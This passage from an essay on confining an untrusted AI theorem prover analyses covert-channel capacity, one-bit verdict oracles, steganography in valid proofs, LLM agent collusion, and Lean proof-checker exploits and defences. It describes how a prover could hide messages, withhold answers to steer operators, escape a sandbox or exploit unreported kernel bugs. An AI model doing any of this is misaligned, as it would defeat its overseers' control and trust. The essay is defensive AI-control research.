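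Gligor applies both methods to a channel in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, in which the receiver finds out whether a shared table of files is full. Three of the four transitions took about 18 milliseconds and the fourth took 30. The shortcut gives 47.28 bits per second and Millen's method gives 47.63, so the extra work of Millen's method made almost no difference. In Gligor's experience with Secure Xenix, the two results differ by at most 20% when a 0 and a 1 take similar times to send.

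The shortcut underestimates capacity when the symbols take very different times. Attempts to slow a channel down can create such a difference, because developers often add a delay only where an operation fails, so that ordinary users don't notice it. Suppose they stretch the longer symbol in the Fibonacci example from two ticks to ten. The average is then 5.5 ticks, and the shortcut gives 0.18 bits per tick. But the sender can use the long symbol less often. Millen's method accounts for this and gives 0.26 bits per tick, so the shortcut misses about 30% of the capacity.

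Neither method can be more accurate than the timings an analyst puts into it. The guide tells analysts to time the fastest operations that could really serve the channel, on a nearly empty machine. It also tells them to measure switching time perhaps a hundred thousand times and keep the minimum. The amount of memory in the machine can also change the result.

Some channels do not fit a finite diagram. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) distinguishes resources that are either exhausted or not from counters that the sender can raise by any amount. A counter has no small set of states, and each use of it can carry several bits. The number of lines in a proof is such a counter, unlike the verdict.

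### Short messages

Capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain over a long time, so a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel with two symbols that slows down with use. The first bit takes 1 tick and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before, so n bits take 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), tends to zero, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers any 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes, although 40 bits would take 35 years. A channel that carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

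Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies what a system may tolerate with three numbers: the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to get out, and its fidelity, meaning how much of it arrives intact. A 10-bit message might be acceptable if it takes a week to get out but not if it takes a second, and a badly garbled message might not matter. They left the numbers to whoever is responsible for the system, since the right values depend on how sensitive the information is. The criterion is more a way of stating requirements than a measurement, so an analyst still has to work out whether a given channel meets them.

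This criterion may well suit a prover. If its operators ask it one question and then wipe it, the channel carries a single verdict and then ceases to exist, so a long-run rate has little meaning. Gligor calls such channels transient and notes that capacity calculations normally leave them out, but that they need analysis if they can leak a lot of data. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a sustained one would. A system that holds an encryption key is an example of the first kind, because a few hundred bits are enough to reveal the key, however slowly they arrive.

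### The chance of guessing a secret

Averages can hide a serious leak even when time is not an issue. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares programs that handle a secret number and publish something about it. Suppose the secret is a 16-bit number, with all 65,536 values equally likely.

The first program publishes the entire secret number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes 1. The second always publishes the last three binary digits. By Shannon's measure, the second program leaks more, at 3 bits compared with an average of 2.17 for the first. However, the first program reveals the secret completely one time in eight, while somebody who sees the second program's output has only a one in 8,192 chance of guessing it. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) retells the first example to explain why Shannon's measures could not show whether a leak was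 damaging.

Smith proposed starting from the guess itself. The vulnerability V of a secret is the probability that an adversary who makes the best possible guess gets it right at the first try. Its min-entropy is log₂(1/V). The min-entropy leakage is the amount by which this falls when the adversary sees the output, or equivalently

leakage = log₂(V after / V before).

A leak of 3 bits therefore makes a correct guess 8 times as likely. For the first program, V rises from 1 in 65,536 to about 1 in 8, a leak of 13 bits, while the second program still leaks 3 bits. Under the new measure, the first program leaks more, as most people would expect.

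Smith also proved that if the program is deterministic and every secret is equally likely, the min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which is also the capacity. Smith noted that this result does not extend to programs that use randomness. For any program, though, the logarithm of the number of outputs is an upper limit on the leakage. An adversary who sees one of N outputs can prepare at most one guess for each. Each guess is right with a probability of at most V, so the chance of success cannot exceed N × V.

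A one-bit verdict can at most double an outsider's chance of guessing a secret, however the prover behaves. If there are a million equally likely possibilities, one verdict can raise the chance from one in a million to two in a million. Twenty verdicts can multiply the original chance by about a million, which is enough to make the guess certain. If there are only two possibilities, such as whether or not a company's private design has a flaw, a single verdict can reveal the answer.

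A single number still cannot describe every threat. Smith considers a third program, which always publishes all but the last three digits of the secret and also leaks 13 bits. This program is more dangerous when the adversary is allowed eight guesses, because eight guesses will always find the secret. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first program may be more dangerous, because the adversary knows when that program has revealed the secret and can avoid guessing when it hasn't.

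Leaks of equal size can also add up differently. Testing whether a secret equals some number leaks 1 bit by Smith's measure, and so does testing whether it is larger than some number. Sixteen well-chosen "larger than" tests identify a 16-bit secret exactly, while sixteen equality tests only sort the 65,536 possible values into 17 groups, one of which contains nearly all the values. A prover that deliberately leaks would presumably use the more efficient test, so its operators should assume that each verdict leaks the maximum of one bit.

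### Channels missing from the list

All of these figures, like the capacity limits Lampson suggested, cover only channels that somebody has found. The US government's evaluation criteria, as Gligor quotes them, asked developers to determine the maximum bandwidth of "each identified channel".

According to Gligor, the easiest way to approximate the total leak from channels that a sender can use at the same time is to add up their rates, though the criteria did not require developers to consider combinations. The sum can overstate the leak even when the list of channels is complete. Shieh describes a system call that checks three shared resources in order and stops at the first failure. Each resource alone can carry 1 bit, but the caller can see only four different results, so the three together carry 2 bits, not 3.

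Adding the sizes of separate leaks can also understate the total. In Millen's single-bit machine, the receiver learns nothing about the sender from the output alone, as long as the third user's flips are random, and nothing from a record of those flips alone. An analyst who examined the two separately would record zero for each, but a receiver who has both gets 1 bit from each look at the machine.

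The limit on a checker's verdict avoids part of this problem, because it holds for everything that passes through the checker. It can be applied without listing what the prover does inside the sandbox, but it still requires a complete list of the ways information can leave. If a prover could signal to another program through an overlooked shared resource at the rate in the Secure Xenix table, about 4 million bits would get out in a day, while the verdict on one problem would carry at most one bit in that time.

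## How much information a checked proof can carry

A prover's operators deliberately let out some of its output, which may be a bare verdict, an answer, a whole proof or a theorem that nobody asked for. How much extra information this output can carry depends on how many acceptable outputs the prover could have chosen from. There are two for a verdict, but nobody knows how to count the acceptable texts of a long proof.

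### A verdict on a theorem chosen in advance

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at the narrowest of these outputs through an invented conversation. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob keeps finding ways around her precautions.

Alice first seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that the currents in the AI's transistors also affect the radio waves that leave the chamber, and that the AI could manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits, released at set times, and suggests asking the AI which of two policies is better. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer, since either one might steer people towards a future that suits the AI. In Alice's final design, people choose theorems beforehand and the AI writes proofs of them in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the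 standard axioms of mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work", but calls it useless.

The theorem is safer than the policy question because the AI has less control over the answer. It could recommend either policy, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound checker. It can only withhold a proof that it has. Asking about a statement and its negation together does not give it more options. The operators might see "proved", "disproved" or nothing, but if the axioms are consistent, the AI can produce at most one of the first two for any given statement, so it can only choose between that result and nothing.

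A thousand verdicts therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. This holds even if the operators choose each question based on earlier verdicts, because each verdict can at most double the number of possible histories. However, choosing questions this way gives the prover more influence. The 2022 LessWrong essay on pivotal acts proposed a theorem checker with one bit of output, but it acknowledges that a prover might withhold answers so that people ask different questions and end up carrying out an unsafe plan. The essay calls this a potentially fatal obstacle.

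The essay suggests two partial remedies. Operators could give problems of varying difficulty to different AIs and stop using any that seem to be holding back, but this requires knowing how hard the problems are, and nobody knows that for open problems. Operators could also decide in advance which question will follow each answer. The essay warns that this would severely limit what people could achieve, because they would have to plan everything themselves. That limitation is serious for somebody who hopes the answers will reveal what to do next, but it matters much less to a mathematician with a fixed list of conjectures, whose next question need not depend on the last verdict.

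In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) tried to remove an AI's motive for withholding a proof. The post imagines a hostile genie that can communicate only through a filter. After exactly ten minutes, the filter reports whether the genie has supplied a proof. If the genie has supplied one, the owner releases it into another world, where it can do no harm. Otherwise, the owner destroys it. Each question goes to a new genie. A genie cannot fake a proof, so it can lie only by withholding one, which leads to its destruction.

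Commenters objected that the genies could coordinate without communicating, if each worked out what the others would do in the same position. Some might then accept destruction so that a later genie could gain power. Christiano answered that this would not happen with an AI that cared only about something like whether somebody pressed its reward button before its punishment button. But according to an edit to the post, nobody can yet prove what a rational agent will do, and a further edit reads, "This scheme doesn't work at all." The limit of one bit per verdict holds whatever the prover's motives, but operators have no comparable guarantee that the prover won't use that bit.

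### Answers that the question determines

If operators ask for something that has only one correct value, they can get more than a verdict without giving the prover more choice. Suppose they ask for the prime factors of a 2,000-digit number in ascending order. Every whole number has only one such list, and a program can check it. The prover can only submit the list or withhold it, so it leaks at most 1 bit, even though the answer has about 2,000 digits. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) treats provably unique answers as the easiest case, because they leave no room for steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking content.

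A theorem usually has many proofs, but a series of questions can single one out. In Christiano's method, the owner asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until a genie finds one. The owner then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and finds the remaining digits the same way. If every genie cooperates, the result is the shortest proof they could find, and the first in alphabetical order among proofs of that length, so no genie has chosen it. The method takes about two questions per bit of the proof.

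A faster version adds random conditions that each rule out half of all possible proofs. One search finds the length of the shortest proof, and another finds how many conditions it takes to leave only one or two candidates. A final genie then provides a proof that meets all the conditions. For a proof a trillion bits long, each search takes about 40 questions, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, making about 80 in total.

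These methods depend on the prover's cooperation. The slow method uses about 2n verdicts to extract n bits, so the verdicts could carry more information than the proof itself. The fast method uses only 80 verdicts, but if the prover withheld proofs during the searches, its operators would impose too few conditions. Many proofs might then satisfy those conditions, and the prover could choose among them in the last round.

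Interactive proofs would close part of this gap. In these proofs, the prover and the checker exchange messages repeatedly, and the checker makes random choices that the prover cannot predict. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, an efficient checker can verify the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. The checker has a small chance of error, which repetition can make negligible. The essay on pivotal acts proposes putting such a checker at the exit from the sandbox.

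An ordinary proof shows that a theorem has a proof of a certain length, while an interactive proof can also show that it has no shorter one. The operators can therefore ask for each bit of the alphabetically first shortest proof, and the prover can only give the correct bit or stay silent. If they end the run at the first silence, they either receive the whole n-bit proof or stop at one of n questions. These n + 1 outcomes carry at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For a trillion-bit proof this is about 40 bits, compared with two trillion for Christiano's slow method.

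However, according to the essay, it is unclear how much extra computation these protocols require of the prover, and they might be too difficult even for advanced AI. In the discussion under his post, Christiano expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but doubted that they could find its shortest proof, let alone prove that no shorter one existed. Requiring a unique answer is therefore more practical for problems like factorization, which already have only one.

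### Answers in a standard form

Correct answers often differ in ways that don't matter. If the answer is a set of 20 objects, the prover can list them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and its choice of order can carry 61 bits. Sorting the list before release removes all 61. Davidad suggests treating other irrelevant differences the same way. A program outside the prover's control would replace each answer with a fixed representative of all the answers equivalent to it, and the leak would then be at most the logarithm of the number of non-equivalent answers. If this is too hard, users could run queries on the answer without seeing it, provided they first proved that equivalent answers would always produce the same result.

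For a Lean proof, such a program could delete comments, rename lemmas by a fixed rule and sort them. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no comments but contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If they could appear in any order, their order could carry about 15 million bits. The true figure is lower because a lemma must come after those it relies on, and a fixed sorting rule would reduce it to zero.

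How much to standardize a proof depends on which proofs count as equivalent. Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a program that followed this rule could release only the verdict that a proof exists. Mathematicians care about the differences between arguments, but the prover could encode information in its choice of argument. There is no agreed definition of when two proofs make the same argument, so it isn't obvious which differences to remove.

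When different answers are not equivalent, davidad suggests bounding the logarithm of their number from above and keeping that capacity very low. He offers "maybe 2 bits per day" as an acceptable threshold, without deriving it. At that rate, operators could release two verdicts a day, and releasing PutnamBench's 672 verdicts would take 11 months. Releasing one of 1,000 non-equivalent proofs of a theorem would use up about five days' allowance.

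Davidad expected that there would often be too many correct answers for this to work. As an alternative, he suggested making the system choose among them almost at random. The more its behavior departed from the average of all correct behaviors, the more information it could be sending, so limiting the departure would limit the leak. He had not worked out the details, and expected the computing time to grow as the permitted leak approached zero. He guessed that this method might in practice limit the leak to about one bit per sentence, which could rule out a leak of a gigabyte but not a much smaller one. If each line of Lean counts as a sentence, the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof could still carry about 2 megabytes, which would take 23,000 years to release at 2 bits a day.

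### A free choice of proof

If the operators release a proof exactly as the prover wrote it, the only limits on what it can carry are its length and the requirement that it be valid. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up a few lines in Mathlib, while the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The prover's choice among proofs that compress to that size could carry at most about 62 billion bits.

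This is only an upper bound, because almost no files of that size are proofs of anything, and nobody knows how many prove the Riemann hypothesis. There is no sign that Alpöge's proof contains a hidden message, although the checks that Sutherland lists were not designed to find one.

Limiting a proof's length would reduce the maximum amount of information it could carry. Sernau and colleagues' later version of the proof is over 200 times shorter in lines. But operators have to set the limit before they know how short a proof can be, and if the limit is too strict, they won't get a proof of the theorem at all.

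They could also restrict the choice at random, much as Christiano's random conditions do. The LessWrong post *How to safely use an optimizer* considers an untrusted system with many satisfactory outputs, a few of which are dangerous. The user accepts only a random one in every m outputs, with m much larger than the number of dangerous outputs but smaller than the number of satisfactory ones. Suppose a theorem has a billion valid proofs of the permitted length, a thousand of them carry something harmful, and m is 100 million. About ten valid proofs will meet the condition, and the chance that any of them is harmful is at most 1 in 100,000. The prover's choice among the ten carries 3.3 bits.

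Operators don't know how many valid proofs there are, so they must find a suitable m by trial. A commenter on the post proposed starting with a huge m and lowering it until a proof appears, when the prover should have only a couple of bits of choice left. The post's author agreed that this was within reach, but warned that it would be quite dangerous if the system was withholding answers, because each time it claimed to have found nothing, the operators would lower m and give it more proofs to choose from.

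### Theorems that the prover proposes

Near the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well as prove them. Bob objects that this would give the AI a rich output channel. If the AI outlined a design for another AI and proved something about it, Bob would worry that the design contained a trap.

Destroying the proof no longer helps much, because the statement itself can carry a message. A statement of 200 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols, can carry up to 1,200 bits, or 1,200 verdicts. Requiring the statement to be true does little to prevent this, since sums of two whole numbers below 1,000 alone provide a million true statements. The operators could instead write a list of candidate theorems and let the prover pick one or none. With 1,023 candidates, its choice would carry at most 10 bits.

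But people would then lose the theorems they had not thought to list. Before Alpöge's proof, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a new result as a byproduct and offered to write it up as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the result, and another staff member worked with Claude to formalize it in Lean. If Claude had been able to return only a verdict on the original question, it would have returned "no accepted proof" and the new result would have been lost. Anyone who saw only that verdict would also have been unable to tell whether Claude had failed to find a proof or was withholding one.

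### Why a valid proof can still hide a message

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who may exchange letters only if the warden can read them. Each letter comes with a code that shows it is genuine. If several codes are valid for the same letter, the sender's choice of code can convey a second message. The warden can read the letter and confirm that the code is valid without detecting the second message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. With a prover, the theorem corresponds to the letter, the proof to the code and the checker to the warden.

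Inspecting a proof more closely may not reveal a hidden message. *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* summarizes earlier work showing that hidden communication is always possible in a system with some entropy, and provably impossible to detect. Even an honest author makes some arbitrary choices among valid texts. If the sender and receiver share a secret, the sender can make these choices depend on the message while they still look like an honest author's to everyone else.

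This result is most worrying when the receiver is a later model or another copy of the prover, since the two might share information that their operators cannot interpret. A mathematician who shares no secret with the prover can be influenced only by content they can notice. A colleague could look for the same content, although persuasive text might still influence them both.

Since inspection cannot be relied on, the remaining approach is to take away the sender's choices. Abdolmaleki and colleagues do this for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. These proofs need randomness, and malicious software on a server could use that randomness to smuggle out secrets. Removing it altogether would make the proofs impossible, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues fix it in advance:

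1. In a preparation phase, before the statement is known, each party publishes one message that commits it to its later random choices.
2. In the execution phase, one party proves the statement to the other while an observer watches.
3. If either party departs from its commitments, the observer rejects the exchange.

After the preparation, the parties cannot feasibly produce two different exchanges, both of which the observer would accept. Abdolmaleki and colleagues define security by a test in which a malicious sender tries to pass one random bit to the receiver during the execution phase. The protocol is secure if the receiver has almost no better than an even chance of guessing the bit in an exchange that the observer accepts.

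The guarantee requires at least one party to be honest during the preparation. If both are dishonest, the goal is impossible except for problems that a computer could solve efficiently without a proof. The single-use construction also assumes that certain mathematical functions are very hard to reverse, and the repeated-use construction assumes fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it.

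An operator could meet the honesty condition by preparing the checker's side, even if the prover was untrustworthy from the start. But the uniqueness property is defined for statements with only one witness, the evidence that a statement is true, which for a theorem is its formal proof. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that the definition extends naturally to several witnesses, but a prover with several formal proofs could presumably still signal through which one it chose.

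*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that might be colluding. Each message must follow a format fixed beforehand, which covers its fields, their order, how numbers are written and the link to the previous message. It must also use public randomness and carry evidence that the sender followed the rules. A small verifier checks all of this and lets a message into the shared record only if it passes.

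Tailor proves an upper limit on how much the accepted messages reveal about the agents' hidden plans. The limit is the information in the permitted content plus an allowance for channels that the format does not fully close, such as timing and tool use. Tailor also shows that if the rules permit M different meanings and let the sender choose among them, the sender can still transmit about log₂ M bits, however standardized the formatting is.

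The experiments are consistent with this, though they used small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tailor trained programs to guess the agents' hidden information from their messages, and measured how much more often the programs were right than the best blind guess. The average advantage was 31.5 percentage points, both when messages were unrestricted and when they were audited but not blocked. Enforcing a fixed format reduced it to zero. That comparison does not show what the extra evidence adds, and producing the evidence took a median of 27.5 seconds per message. The advantage was highest for planning and negotiation, at about 35 points, compared with 2 for summarization. Tailor attributes the high advantage in planning to the larger number of acceptable plans.

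For a prover, operators could likewise fix the layout, names and order of a proof and reject any file that departed from them. The prover could still encode information in its choice between different arguments. Tailor's remedy is to settle such choices with public randomness, which is hard to do for proofs because nobody can list all the proofs of a difficult theorem and pick one at random.

### Is the safest version useless?

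*Safe but useless* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares the one-bit oracle to scissors so blunt that they can only cut clay. Such scissors are probably safe, but nobody knows how cutting clay could save the world from other dangerous AI. In the dialogue, Bob says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies this danger, mostly thinks up theorems rather than proving them. If it had always had the oracle, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but the institute's own field might be ahead by only a week or a month.

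The replies to this objection concede much of it. The essay on pivotal acts argues that repeated yes-or-no questions could produce software and hardware designs that meet a formal specification. But it suggests that such designs would not be enough for a pivotal act, meaning one decisive enough to avert catastrophe from AI. It describes nanotechnology as powerful enough, but leaves open whether anyone could specify it mathematically. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* thought that getting formal proofs from an untrusted system was fairly safe, but added that "producing formal proofs isn't pivotal".

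But mathematics is valuable for other reasons, and the oracle looks much better by that standard. When Bob calls it useless, Alice first suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. In November 2026 the hypothesis turned out to be provable. Mathlib already contained the statement, so this was a theorem chosen in advance. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and a trustworthy "proof accepted" would have been enough to remove that assumption from all of them. Volunteers have already combined the theorem with an earlier formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, a classical statement about sums of divisors. In principle, they could have done this without knowing anything about how the proof works.

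However, one bit from a sealed machine would probably have convinced fewer people. The Lean and Mathlib communities could vouch for the proof so quickly because dozens of people had compiled the code and reproduced the same export. Sutherland also put the export online for anybody to test. If the operators had destroyed the proof, outsiders would have had to trust their account of what happened inside the sandbox. Running several checkers before destroying it would protect against a bug in one of them, but not against a dishonest operator. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle protect against a dishonest operator, though producing one for a 61-gigabyte file might take a great deal of computation.

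A verdict also does not show why a theorem holds, but publishing the full text has not immediately made this clear either. According to Maier, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end as of November 22, including Alpöge, who had chosen not to publish a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. In the first few days, mathematicians could do little more with the 17 million lines than confirm that the theorem was true.

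Operators could at first release only the verdict and keep the proof sealed, which is less secure than destroying it but lets them release the full text later. If the theorem turned out to matter enough, they could look for a shorter proof, put it into a standard form and then decide whether to let anyone read it.

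## What the proof checker can be trusted to block

The limit of one bit per verdict assumes that the checker returns the right verdict and nothing else. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, operators have to trust the final checker, which could let them down in three ways:

- The checker accepts a proof of a false theorem.
- The checker rightly accepts a theorem, but the formal statement does not mean what people think it means.
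- Code in the prover's submission escapes from the checker and acts on the machine around it.

Only escaping code breaks confinement directly. A checker that accepts false theorems still returns only a verdict, although the prover gains more control over which one. If the operators ask about a statement and its negation, a faulty checker would let the prover choose among "proved", "disproved" and nothing, so the leak would rise from 1 bit to log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. The greater harm would be to anyone who relied on the false theorem. A misunderstood statement adds no bits if people wrote it. Escaping code could read files, alter the checker or send data through anything the machine is connected to, and the number of verdicts would no longer limit the leak.

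### A Lean file is a program

Lean has to run parts of a source file to read it. Tactics are programs, and authors can write their own. They can also invent notation, which is convenient for mathematicians whose fields have their own symbols, and supply the code that translates it into Lean's core language.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post by a formal methods researcher and a Lean programmer, describes how much freedom a Lean file has. A file can even change what the "theorem" command does, so its source may mean something quite different from what it appears to. Its code can also read from and write to the disk, and sometimes importing the file is enough to run that code. If the code tampers with the installed copy of Lean, later checks on the same machine can't be trusted.

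A proof term cannot do any of this, because the kernel only reads it as data. But Lean normally stores proof terms in compiled files that also contain executable code, along with memory addresses that Lean follows without checking. A separate tool therefore exports the definitions, theorems and proof terms to a plain text file. The LessWrong post calls this file a "narrow, inert channel" between the attacker and the people checking the proof. It can still carry a hidden message, but it contains no code for the checker to run.

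The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. A proof is honest if its author is trying to produce a valid one, even if it contains mistakes or buggy tactics, and malicious if it is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The chapter classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, so an operator should treat everything an AI prover submits the same way.

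For everyday work, the chapter recommends looking for the blue double check mark that the editor shows beside a proved theorem. The next step is to print the axioms a proof depends on, which reveals unfinished steps and extra assumptions in anything it imports. lean4checker then replays the stored proofs through the kernel, in case a tactic added a theorem without the kernel checking it. However, lean4checker reads the compiled files without validating their format, and an attacker may already have compromised the machine while Lean was building them. For high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, the chapter recommends the tool Comparator.

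Lean can mark an invalid proof as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean gives its blue check marks to a short, meaningless proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in a low-level text-handling function, not in the kernel's logic. The security company found the bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

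### How Comparator works

Comparator takes two Lean files. The challenge contains the theorem's statement with a gap where the proof should be, and somebody trustworthy has to write it. The solution repeats the statement and fills the gap. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Comparator's developer Henrik Böving explained that the design treats the solution as "arbitrarily evil". The tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, lists the steps:

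1. Compile the challenge in a sandbox, then export the result to text in a sandbox.
2. Do the same with the solution.
3. Check that the statement, and every definition it depends on, is identical in the two exports.
4. Check that the proof uses only axioms on a list the operators have approved.
5. Run Lean's kernel on the exported solution. Operators can also run nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust.

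If every step succeeds, the solution proves the statement in the challenge, uses no unapproved axioms and has passed the kernel's check. Böving explained that the export runs as a separate process because a malformed compiled file might take over whatever program reads it. If that program also reported the verdict, the attacker could make it print "accept". With a separate process, the attacker can only pass bad data to the next step. Excluding these precautions, the checking logic was only 176 lines of code when Böving described it.

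The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The challenge, everything it imports and the build settings are trustworthy.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other hostile file, on that machine, since this could have altered the challenge.
- The operators have installed the right sandboxing and export tools, and the solution cannot escape from the sandbox.
- The kernel is correct or, if nanoda also runs, at least one of the two kernels is.
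- The account that runs Comparator has no special privileges.

The sandbox in turn relies on the operating system and the hardware. The documented command works around a known vulnerability in the sandboxing tool, which the developers expect Linux 7.1 to fix.

Comparator protects the verdict but not confidential data, because the solution's code can read the machine's entire file system while it compiles. This hardly matters for a competition, but an operator who wants confinement should run Comparator on a machine that holds nothing confidential and release only the verdict.

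In Böving's test, checking one proof took 20 seconds on a single processor core, including a fresh check of all of Mathlib. That is fast enough for a final judgment but too slow for training a prover by trial and error, which Böving guessed would need checks of about a second or less. In the same discussion, Jason Rute warned that without a fast and reasonably secure checker, developers would train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end and might not notice. Operators who use Comparator only for the final check may therefore be testing a prover that was trained against a weaker checker.

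### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

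As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left out a check on part of certain complicated data types. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one, and the disproof contained an expression that both accepted because of the missing checks. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were found at the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

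On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported it. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour, but the disproof had already been public for three days. They could respond that quickly only because someone had told them about the bug. A prover that found such a bug and did not report it could keep using it until someone else found it.

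The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference warned that an attacker could exploit the Collatz bug even through Comparator, and advised users to update both nanoda and Lean. The exploit worked through the inert export file because the error lay in how the kernel checked the data. Six days earlier, the notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had described a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents.

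Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several other programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, list six actual or possible soundness bugs, which might let a false theorem through. Two of them, including the Collatz bug, affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel.

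In September, the notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove False, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. Two relied on kernel bugs, and nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of these. The third relied on a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. All three required deliberately constructed input, so they are a concern mainly when checking the output of an untrusted prover and pose little danger to mathematicians checking their own work.

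The memory error is the most worrying for confinement. Comparator runs the kernel inside its own process. According to its documentation, this should be safe because the worst possible result is accepting an invalid proof. But attackers can often use memory errors to run their own code. The release notes mention nothing worse than a proof of False, so this may not have been possible here. Still, operators could put the kernel in a separate sandbox with little effort, and report a crash as "no accepted proof" so that crashing does not become a third outcome.

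### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded with more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel, all inside a sandbox. A stricter mode adds four other kernels and a version of the official kernel that is meant to stop when its memory becomes corrupted, instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

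One of the new kernels, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that it describes something set theory can construct. Since nothing in set theory can make False true, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of False. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche is still fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

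The proof assumes that the set theory itself is consistent, which is a slightly stronger assumption than most mathematicians make explicitly. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026), earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms are consistent together with the existence of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. Few people would expect a prover to find a contradiction in these axioms. A more practical concern is that the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a flawed proof through.

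De Moura also acknowledges that con-leche could still go wrong if there is a bug in the compiler that built it or in Lean's runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels is much safer. A third kernel, lean4lean, was still a few months from full verification in October.

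Proof size can also limit independent checking. A proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has over 50 million lines, almost four times as many as Anthropic's Fermat proof, and some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this big, which will need more compact export files and a way to recheck only what has changed. The 17-million-line Riemann proof did pass several independent checkers a month later, so the limit is not absolute. But if checking takes too much computation, operators will be tempted to skip the extra kernels on the largest proofs, which are also the hardest for people to inspect.

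### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are much use. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. When the Collatz disproof finally tested Lean's second checker, that checker failed too. Paulson sees storing proofs for a second checker as a burden that brings no benefit if that checker is also faulty.

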